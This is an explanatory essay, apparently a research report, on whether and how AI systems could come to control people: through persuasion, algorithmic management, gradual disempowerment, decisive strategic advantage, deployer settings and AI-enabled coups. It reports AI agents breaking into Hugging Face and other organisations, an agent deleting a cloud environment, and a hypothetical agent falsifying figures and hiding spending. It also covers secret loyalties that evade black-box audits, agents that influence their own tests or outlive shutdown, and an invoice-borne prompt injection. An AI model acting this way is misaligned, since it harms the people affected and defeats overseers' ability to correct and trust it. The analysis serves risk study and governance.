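The human experts had good reasons to try hard. The best performers won up to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching made no statistically significant difference. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

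The AI models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly human speed and message length, the models did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Persuasion correlated more closely with the number of claims than with the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when a partner had made things up.

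The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by just under 7p. This is also some evidence on whether AI could raise money, though the sums were tiny and went to a well-known charity.

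Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but more than half of the opponents still did not support the proposal. This method is too unreliable to count as control, because no one could depend on it to change a particular person's mind.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

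The weakest part of this route is how long the persuasion lasts, at least when the system has only one conversation with each person. Millions of people talk to the same chatbot every week, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. If each conversation permanently shifted someone's view by 2 points, ten would shift it by 20, but people might also stop listening or hear the opposite case from another chatbot. The participants were paid volunteers discussing subjects in which many had no strong stake. Persuading people to give up their savings or their vote would be harder.

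Trial and error could make AI systems better at persuasion. The researchers told these models which strategy to use, but a developer could instead reward a model whenever it changed someone's opinion, even if it did so by lying. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their conversations, partly because others could use them, together with the recorded changes in opinion, to train persuasion models.

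Persuading someone once can be enough if the resulting act is hard to undo. An engineer who gives an AI agent administrator access might regret it the next morning, but the agent may have used it by then. Brief persuasion is more useful for seizing power than for ruling a population, because a seizure might need only a few people to make a mistake at the right moment.

In the experiments, people chose the AI's aim and which side it argued, so any power belonged to those people. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore worry that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide what they will argue for.

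### Working for software

Software can control people without persuading them if they depend on it for their income. Some warehouses and delivery firms already use it to assign work, measure performance and start dismissals.

Documents that The Verge published in 2019 described an Amazon system that tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said that managers could overrule it. Uber said that its staff had reviewed decisions to remove drivers from its app for alleged fraud, but in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that in several cases the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

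The software has a great deal of power over a driver who loses his living this way. It determines whether he works, he may not know why, and he cannot argue with it. But the managers who use the software are in control, as they are with the warehouse software that assigns shifts. Uber and Amazon chose what to measure and set the thresholds, and they could change either. The software was not using its position to get anything for itself, and a court could order the company to explain the decisions.

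However, the company can also lose control of the software. A manager who has the authority to overrule it but never does is no longer exercising control. If the company then dismisses the people who knew how to do the scheduling by hand, switching the software off becomes expensive. After enough years, nobody there may be able to explain the software's choices or run the workplace without it. The workers would still be under control, but it would be harder to say whether the company or the software controlled them.

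To control people this way, an AI system would also have to use its decisions to pursue something its owners did not want, and they would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. The Amazon and Uber cases don't show this, but they do show that companies will give software authority over people's livelihoods long before it is capable of taking that authority itself.

### Handing power over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control through many decisions of this kind, even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed its owner. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.

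People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. Pay for labour equals about 60% of American economic output and consumer spending about 70%, though the two figures overlap because people spend what they earn. Firms sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that replaced theirs. Wages would shrink, so people would have less to spend and businesses would have less reason to make what they want.

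States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. This gives the public some influence even over a dictator, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their money from oil or similar sources and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and using AI for its policing would need its citizens even less.

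Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote most of what people read and were also a large part of the audience. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became training material for later models. Models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

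Losing influence over the economy weakens people's hold on the state, which they might have hoped to use to repair the loss. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If they try to protect themselves by voting, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and voters may get much of their news from AI systems. Losing influence over both the economy and the state also makes it harder for people to resist a change in culture.

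This route requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, and competition to push firms and governments into using it. Institutions then have to stop needing people, stop serving them, and become impossible to reform. Learning without human examples would speed up the early steps, since developers would no longer need people to produce training material. The most doubtful step in the argument is that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed them.

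### Ownership, votes and jobs

People could live on the profits of AI systems and still lose control over decisions, although owning the systems might let them keep their power, as landlords keep income and influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich through ownership or government payments. They call the result "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Owners who cannot follow what their companies are doing will tend to approve whatever the software proposes.

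Ownership is a stronger defence than this reply suggests, because even an owner who takes no interest in a company can sell it or replace its managers. But it would help owners far more than everyone else, and many people own very little. It also depends on the state still being willing to enforce property rights through its courts and police.

People can vote whether or not their work is needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies look after them well, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive easy money if they are in place first. Both examples challenge the claim that states serve only the people they need, but neither tests it fully. Norway still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

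Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but have less influence. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Governments that automated their police could also ignore strikes and protests, which have often forced governments to respect a vote. This reply is plausible for a state that automates everything. A country that kept human judges, officers and officials would be harder to capture, even if it ran less efficiently. It might also fall behind rivals that automated, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the fear of falling behind to push governments towards automation.

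Economists have another objection, based on comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at every task, the two could still produce more by dividing the work. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or make 20 designs, while a person can write 2 reports or make 1 design. To make one design, the AI system gives up 5 reports, but the person gives up only 2. If the person makes one design instead of the AI system, they produce 3 more reports between them, so there is still a job for the person.

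The objection is correct that people would still have jobs, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on. The AI system can make that design in 3 minutes, so no employer would pay a person more for it than the cost of 3 minutes of AI time. The person can therefore earn up to £10 an hour if AI time costs £200 an hour, but only 10p if it costs £2. Comparative advantage protects people only while AI remains scarce and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become plentiful and cheap, because developers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. They add that AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land and energy, which people need whatever they earn.

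The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving while this happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. A war, a financial crash or a public revolt against automation could interrupt that progress. Gradual change also gives people more time to react than a sudden seizure of control would, if they notice it.

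It could be difficult to notice early that people are losing control to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Workers' share of American output, the longest-running of these measures, had stayed near 60% for over a century when they wrote, so by that measure the loss of control had not begun. But in a simplified model they adapt from economists' work, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, people could be earning more than ever a few years before their work stopped being worth much.

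## Would that control be partial or total?

AI systems could take over a bank's lending without controlling the courts, or run one country while the others governed themselves. Several things might keep their control partial, including their need for human workers and competition from rival systems. But some of these obstacles look temporary, and partial control could still be disastrous if nobody could undo it in time.

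### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues argue that people are in control only if they can set goals and change them when circumstances change. When snow blocks a delivery company's usual road, the company has to choose another route, delay the parcels or give up on them. If it can do none of these, it has lost control of the parcels even though its trucks still work.

People also need a working control loop, which means they have to sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then sense again to see what the action changed. A thermostat does this when it measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating. If the thermometer sticks, the room may freeze even though the heater works.

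A controller also needs a wide enough range of responses, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "variety". A small heater can't keep a room warm in a blizzard, and neither can a powerful one if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. A missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once.

The last requirement is alignment, which means that the parts of a system work towards the goals of the whole. A delivery company has a problem if a driver steals parcels, but not if the driver learns the guitar in the evenings. Alignment and variety often conflict, because giving drivers more freedom helps them cope with surprises but also gives them more ways to work against the company.

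An AI system that tried to control people would have to meet the same four requirements, and it would have to sense, predict and outmanoeuvre those people, among other things.

### Control of what, and by whom?

Chin and colleagues also claim that control comes in levels. A driver who skids on a wet road loses control of the truck for a moment but may still deliver the parcels on time. Conversely, people might choose their own meals, jobs and friends but have no influence over whether their country goes to war.

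The other claim is that control is relative to whoever holds it. When a driver steals a truckload of goods, the company loses control of them and the driver gains it. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may likewise gain control that they lose.

Sometimes people lose control of a system without any AI gaining it. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of one of Amazon's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon lost control of the service, but Kiro did not gain any useful control over it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, ordinary trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that the American stock market briefly collapsed, but no program gained control of the market.

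Chin and colleagues also offer a notation that helps to separate partial from total loss of control. They write f(g, s) = yes when someone has a plausible goal, g, and a system, s, that can reliably achieve it. People have lost control of a goal if f(g, s) = no for every system available to them. A total loss would then mean losing control of every goal, but hardly any loss would be total by that standard, since even a prisoner can decide which side to sleep on.

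Absolute control is impossible for a similar reason. No control loop is perfect, no system has a response to every event, and anyone who works through others has to leave some decisions to them. These limits apply to AI systems as much as to people, but they are not very comforting. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog's help and doesn't need to direct each sheep. An AI system with that much control over people would need no more. In practice, "total" control would mean deciding the most important matters for nearly everyone, with no realistic way for people to take those decisions back.

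### Three degrees of loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible losses of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It places 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales, using economic damage as a rough measure, and divides them into three degrees of loss of control.

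A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and the damage falls below the threshold American officials use for events of national importance. A **bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A **strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. Stix and colleagues give the example of human extinction. They stress that the boundaries are not exact.

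The Kiro outage was clearly a deviation. The attack on Hugging Face was probably one too, since OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing.

The scheme works less well for lasting control over people who are still alive. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Economic damage would also be a poor measure of it, since a population living comfortably under AI rule might show none. Extinction would end control over people because nobody would be left to control, so the worst outcome on Stix and colleagues' scale is not the most complete form of control.

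### Workers, electricity and chips

People make the chips that AI systems run on, maintain the buildings that house them, and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. A system that killed or badly antagonised those people would soon stop working. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI could do without humanity any time soon.

If AI systems depended on human workers, that would be a weak reason to expect people to stay free. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people enslaved. Dependence gives workers power only if they can refuse to work, which requires them to know what is happening, act together and survive the consequences. Surviving the consequences could become harder. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries all relied on the same data centres, engineers who cut the power would also cut off those services for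 their neighbours.

AI systems' physical dependence on people therefore protects people better from extinction than from domination. It offers no protection against gradual disempowerment, because in that case people keep the machines running willingly.

### Rival systems and rival owners

New technologies usually spread. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which discusses one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book. A small group with a better technology tends to sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps it to itself, the rest of the world will usually catch up, since the rest of the world can do far more research. Even in wartime, allies share their technology until only a handful of competing sides remain.

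Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion, still a modest share of world output. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. A company that spent $100 billion, however, would need to become only 100 times more productive to reach the same total.

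Rivalry between AI systems is a good reason to doubt that a single system would rule everyone, but a weaker reason to think that people would rule themselves. The European empires kept one another from controlling the whole world, but that did little for the people they colonised. Several AI systems could divide power among themselves, by agreement or after a fight, and leave people with none. Their rivalry would protect people only if some of the systems remained under human direction and were strong enough to affect the outcome.

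Competition also has to be real. Chin and colleagues cite a finding that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Suppose that five institutions each have a 10% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The chance that all five fail in the same year is 1 in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if all five use the same model and a single flaw would make them all fail.

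### Can anyone predict a society well enough to run it?

Ashby and Roger Conant argued that a good controller needs a good model of whatever it controls. Societies are hard to model, partly because people respond to attempts to manage them. If a police force predicts a protest and closes the square, the protesters will meet somewhere else next time. Chin and colleagues report that results apparently became less accurate when AI simulations replaced opinion polls.

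Some social theorists go further. Watson and Brezovec, as Chin and colleagues describe them, hold that control over a political system is a fantasy and that outsiders can only disturb the system and see how it reacts. Chin and colleagues reply that this is often enough. The delivery company can't predict every turn a driver will take, but it can offer a bonus for parcels that arrive on time.

The reply seems right, and it applies to harsher methods than bonuses. A dictator can make it harder for citizens to organise by restricting where they go and what they say, without having to predict what each of them will do. An AI system with poor foresight could do the same by making society simpler. Unpredictability does rule out detailed, long-term control over a free and varied society. It might also lead an AI system to wreck institutions it was trying to manage, and then neither it nor people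 would control them.

### Intelligence without power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without taking charge of them. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that people became powerful by using tools and not through raw intelligence, so a more intelligent system would not automatically be more powerful.

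The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas of life, but Patel points out that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came from the party, the police and the army, which carried out his orders.

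This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone would let a machine rule the world, but it doesn't show that AI systems will lack power. Stalin didn't start with an army either. He gained his position over years, largely by controlling appointments inside an organisation that already had power. And if power comes from tools, anything that can use those tools could gain it, and AI agents are increasingly able to use them.

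Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators set the pace. In his slides, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Turning the model into a product that a law firm can rely on takes much longer, and changing how the firm works takes longer still.

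Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct problems, but it wouldn't guarantee that they did. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of control. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for the computer's owner to adopt it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make AI the same kind of technology as earlier ones.

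*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* takes Narayanan to expect that AI will make most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Tim Cook makes now. It admits that this may misread him, but asks what people would have left to do once machines had replaced their brains as they once replaced their muscles. One answer is that the chief executive would still choose the company's aims and could reject any decision. People would then keep the highest level of control, provided the executive understood enough to know when to use it.

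### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's best-known argument that control could be total concerns a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whoever had it could form a "singleton", a single decision-making body able to solve all major global coordination problems. A country or company might have the advantage and not use it to form one. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thinks an AI system would be more likely than a human group to use the advantage.

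How large an advantage an AI system would need to dominate the world depends on everyone else's strength. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI system could kill a large part of humanity and perish in the process without dominating anyone.

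Bostrom's argument depends on the speed of progress. According to Grace's summary, leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much a three-month lead matters depends on how much can change in that time. The following table assumes that two projects improve at the same steady rate, with one three months behind the other.

| Time in which a system's capability doubles | Leader's advantage |
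|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

If capability doubles every year, the second project is a close competitor, but if it doubles every week, the second project is too far behind to matter. The table doesn't show how likely the faster rate is, because "capability" is vague and nobody knows whether an AI system could improve so fast. But it helps explain why people who agree that rivals will be only months apart can still disagree about whether one of them could take over. Christiano doesn't expect a very fast change, but he accepts that one could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world.

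A system might also win without being stronger than everyone else combined. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader cites Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others reply that the Spaniards benefited from European diseases and large numbers of local allies. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could have human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between people and ending up in charge. That makes the comparison more relevant, but people remember Cortés and Pizarro because they succeeded, so their victories are little evidence of how often such attempts fail.

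### Would copies of a system act as one?

A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. If all the copies shared a goal, none would have a reason to defect, which would give them an advantage over human conspirators. Bostrom thinks AI might solve the problem of loyalty in this way, and that this is one of the factors that could widen a project's lead.

Grace points out that a model could outperform all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people would be using its copies for different purposes. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller are on opposite sides, as AlphaZero was when it played chess against itself. Being identical doesn't make systems cooperate if each can succeed without the others, or does better when the others do worse.

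The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides, since many agents worked together despite their separate assignments and others refused. But all of them belonged to one developer. Agents with different owners would find it harder to reach one another, and might gain less from cooperating.

### Doing without people

Robots could end AI's dependence on human labour. Chin and colleagues list factories, warehouses and operating theatres among the places where AI-driven robots already work, but people still design, supply and repair them. To do without people, AI systems would need robots that could mine metals, make chips, keep power stations running and build more robots. These robots would also have to cope with floods, broken parts and other problems that human workers solve by improvising. In Ashby's terms, they would need far more variety than a machine that does one job in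 a tidy building. If even one necessary step still required people, AI would remain partly dependent on them.

This makes it very hard to picture a sudden takeover, with present technology, by an AI system that needs no people. But a system that already had power over a government or a few large companies could have people build the robots, and many of those people would see it as an ordinary job. The system's need for human labour would then be an obstacle to total control only until the robots were finished.

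### When small losses add up

Control could also become total without a decisive moment, through partial losses that nobody reverses. Chin and colleagues say the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. The loss of each compartment was limited, but the crew's control of the ship depended on how many flooded together.

Losses of control accumulate when people don't keep the means to recover from them. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could change course because people still knew how to do the work. If every company had made the same choice for thirty years, there might have been nobody with those skills left to hire.

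Some experiments suggest that skills can fade much faster than that. In one that Chin and colleagues cite, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A short test on fractions can't show what happens to a profession over decades. People could presumably relearn fractions, but it would be harder to relearn how to run a tax system while it is failing.

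Stix and colleagues think that society is likely to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability that a misaligned goal or a malfunction could cause a loss of control. This is a forecast, but it accurately describes how accumulated access could be dangerous. Each grant of access may look harmless when it is made, and the total matters only if something goes wrong.

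### Five kinds of control

The table assumes that AI systems make most of the routine decisions in five areas, and that institutions otherwise work as they do in democracies today. The times are rough estimates.

| Area | Who sets the goals | Who can reverse a decision | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | The lender, within the law | The lender's staff, a regulator or a court | Days if the lender agrees, months or years if it doesn't |
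| News selection | The platform, and to some extent its users | The platform | Hours for the feed, but readers may keep the beliefs they formed |
| A power grid | The grid company and its regulator | Engineers in the control room | Minutes for a setting, days after a blackout, longer if equipment burns out |
| An army | The government and its commanders | Commanders, until a weapon strikes | Seconds or minutes, and never once someone is dead |
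| A government | Voters and the politicians they elect | Courts, parliament and voters | Weeks to years, or never if the system also controls the courts and elections |

People set the goals in every row, so none comes close to a total loss of human control. The rows differ mainly in whether people can reverse a decision before it causes harm.

Credit looks like the mildest case, because an applicant can try another bank, although that helps less if all the banks use the same model. But decisions about money can ruin lives when mistakes are corrected slowly. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to pick out "high-risk" applicants for benefits. The software discriminated against certain groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The system had power only over the files it scored, and people could have overruled it at any time.

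A news feed is easy to change, but its effects are hard to trace. A reader can't appeal against the omission of an article, and may not know that the article existed. This loss of control is in sensing, but it can weaken people's control in the other four areas, because voters who are badly informed about a government are less able to correct it.

A fault can spread through a power grid faster than an engineer can read the alarm. The authority to overrule the software is then little use, so people have to build in their control beforehand, for instance by dividing the grid so that one section can fail without bringing down the rest. They can usually restore the electricity afterwards, but patients who depended on it may have died.

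Military action can be fast and do irreversible harm. Chin and colleagues imagine a country whose AI system for monitoring a border starts making too many mistakes. The government sends troops to guard the border during repairs, and the neighbouring state thinks an invasion has begun. People's attempt to regain full control causes the war, even though the original fault was small and fixable and the AI system never gained control of anything.

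A government is the most serious case, though often the slowest, because it oversees the other four. Its regulators can order a bank to explain its actions, and its courts can hold a grid company to account. An AI system that ran those regulators and courts would control the means of correcting its own mistakes. Elections would still give people a way to end that control, but only every few years, and only if officials who no longer understood the system could carry out the voters' decision.

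Partial control is therefore a serious danger when it extends to something people can't replace or repair, or to the institutions they would use to repair everything else. Ten minutes of control over a nuclear arsenal could kill more people than decades of control over lending. A system that controlled only the courts and the counting of votes would make a small share of a country's decisions, but it could stop people from ever regaining control of the others.

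## How much depends on who deploys the system?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a loss of control: a system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Developers shape the first two in training. The setting depends largely on the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use. According to the report, the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend heavily on that setting.

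Three features of the setting matter most. *Criticality* is the importance of what the system deals with, such as a power grid or a payment network. *Access* means the channels and resources through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* are the actions the deployer allows it to take, such as running code or spending money.

Access is different from permission. An employee with a key to the stockroom has access to it, even if the rules forbid going in. OpenAI's agents had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but they found a way to reach its servers. A deployer who forbids an action without blocking it is relying on the agent to obey.

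### One agent in three jobs

Suppose an agent has learned in training to falsify figures when it can't meet a target honestly. Three deployers give the same agent different jobs.

| Job | Criticality | Access | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant to a chemist | Low | A folder of articles, on a computer with no internet connection | Read the articles and write summaries |
| Purchasing agent for a furniture company | Moderate | Email, the web and the company's accounts | Place and pay for orders |
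| Operator of a regional power grid | Very high | Sensors and switches across the grid | Change power flows without asking |

Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent to search a folder for evidence that a new glue is safe. The agent finds too little and invents two experiments. She may waste weeks on them, but the agent can't order chemicals, email anyone or copy itself to another computer. It can cause harm only through what she does with its answer, and she can check whether the experiments are in the folder. If she publishes the summary without checking, other people may rely on it, so isolating the agent limits its actions more than its influence.

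The furniture company tells its agent to cut costs by 10%. The agent could hide spending in another department's budget, or split a large order into small ones that don't need approval. Outsiders could also exploit the agent's access. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice with hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. This would be a danger even if the agent otherwise behaved well.

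The company can cap these losses. If its payment software allows at most 40 orders a day of up to £500 each, and an accountant checks them every five days, the agent can misspend no more than £100,000 between checks. Daily checks would lower that to £20,000.

On the grid, the agent has a target for keeping power lines below a certain temperature. If it falsifies the readings, engineers may not know that a line is overheating. When the line fails, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may fail too. A spending limit can't contain these failures. The grid company could let the agent make recommendations but have only its engineers operate the switches, or it could install separate equipment that disconnects a hot line whatever the agent reports.

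The agent is equally capable and equally dishonest in all three jobs, so the large differences in possible harm come entirely from the deployers' choices. But those choices protect people only if the setting is what the deployer thinks it is. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because someone had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A more capable agent might also change its own setting, for example by persuading the chemist to run a program on a computer that is connected to the internet. Restrictions also slow work down and cost money, so deployers face pressure to loosen them.

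### Hazards inside an AI company

Developers are often the first to deploy their own systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a coding agent used inside the imaginary company that made it, where it may be able to change the software that trains and monitors it. They based the company on laws and on documents published by real developers. They borrow methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen because of how people and machines interact, even when no single part has failed.

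They find eight hazards and pair each with a condition that would prevent it. The last column of the table lists who might be able to bring about that condition, based mostly on the roles in their model.

| Hazard | What would prevent it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Grant only what the task needs, and withdraw it afterwards | The engineer who assigns the task |
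| Staff use the agent's output without an effective independent check | Hold the output until someone has checked it | The code reviewer, who can reject it |
| Staff see only what automatic filters pass on | Let staff open the unfiltered records | The team that runs the monitoring |
| The safeguards are too weak for the model | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model | The executive in charge of safety |
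| The agent gets a task beyond anything it has proved fit for | Define its limits and stop tasks that exceed them | The safety team and the engineer who assigns the task |
| The agent acts faster than people can step in | Slow it down or delay the effect of its actions | The engineers who run the computing platform |
| The agent influences the tests or data that people use to judge it | Create and maintain them independently | A separate testing team or an outside auditor |
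| Other systems depend on the agent so much that nobody can safely shut it down | Keep a working way to do without it | Senior managers |

Some of these hazards are harder to remove than they look. An engineer may withdraw a permission while the agent still holds a login token issued under the old rules. If the agent has already used the extra permission, someone also has to find and delete any accounts it created. A shutdown can fail because the agent has started other programs that keep running without it. Unchecked code may spread into other software before anyone notices a fault, and the company then has to trace everything that used it.

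In OpenAI's July tests, the safeguards were too weak for the model. An executive could have strengthened them without any advance in AI research.

It is less clear who has the authority to act. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found an executive-level safety officer who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody with a stated responsibility for pausing a model or keeping its access policy up to date. Someone may still have these responsibilities without the companies publishing it. OpenAI paused much of its work in September, so someone there can evidently order a pause, but outsiders can't tell who that is or what would make them do it.

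The safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Staff grant an exception to finish an urgent job, delete an alarm that has never caught anything, and forget to update the agent's instructions when a new model arrives. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressures push all of them toward weaker safeguards.

Suppose a company has four independent safeguards, and each misses one in ten harmful changes. Only 1 in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four become looser until each misses three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get through. Tripling each safeguard's miss rate therefore lets through 81 times as many harmful changes.

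Governments can make companies look for such problems. Stix and colleagues note that a California law, Senate Bill 53, counts loss of control among the critical incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk. Carlucci and colleagues object that neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. They also want companies to report figures that change over time, such as the number and age of the exceptions they have granted, and to give the sensitive details only to an auditor.

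The hazards listed are candidates, and other analysts would probably draw up a somewhat different list. The list includes no estimates of how likely each hazard is, because those would require records that only the companies have.

### Deployers who want power

Everyone in that imaginary company is trying to keep the agent under control. A deployer who wants power over other people might build an equally well-controlled system and use it against them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider this danger about as important as that of AI taking power for itself, and much more neglected.

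In an AI takeover, people develop AI that is more capable than they are, and the AI, which has aims of its own, seizes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the same kind of AI, and the AI seizes power for that group. Much of the reasoning about how a very capable system could defeat everyone else applies to both.

Coups have always needed people to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but some of their forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in three ways.

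A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. He would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to break the law, or worry that one of them would warn the newspapers.

The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty to themselves into their systems. An army might buy robots that pass every security test and obey its generals for years, until the project's leaders give them a different order. Those leaders would not need a position in the army, because the army would already have deployed robots loyal to them.

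A few people at an AI company or in government could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to design weapons, plan strategy, break into computers or influence the public. A company's chief executive would normally need hundreds of experts for such a project, and some would object, but with enough copies of a capable model, he might not need any experts.

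The argument depends on AI that doesn't yet exist. No army could replace its soldiers with machines today, and human troops could refuse to take part in a coup that relied on them for even one essential task. Exclusive access would also be less of an advantage if rival developers were only a few months behind. But an AI could have secret loyalties while being much less capable than superhuman AI, and researchers have already begun to test such loyalties.

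*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes small-scale trials with models that researchers had trained to favour a particular party. Tests that examined the models only from the outside seldom detected the loyalty, though they did better when the testers knew which party to look for. Checking the training data reliably exposed it. That is encouraging for an honest company worried about a disloyal engineer, but less so for its customers, who usually can't see the data. If the company's leaders planted the loyalty, they would also control the data that could reveal it.

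### Can anyone stop such a deployer?

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, share their most capable systems with several groups, and set and enforce rules against misuse, including misuse by their own staff. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, to supervise the leading projects more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

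These measures try to keep plotters dependent on other people's cooperation. A general who had to use systems from three companies, each built to refuse unlawful orders, would have to get past three sets of safeguards. This protection works only if the suppliers are independent and none will relax its rules to win the contract.

A dispute between Anthropic and the American military shows how hard that second condition may be to meet. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and refused to loosen those limits. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then made deals with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.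 Anthropic's limits applied only to its own models, so a customer who rejected them could use another company's.

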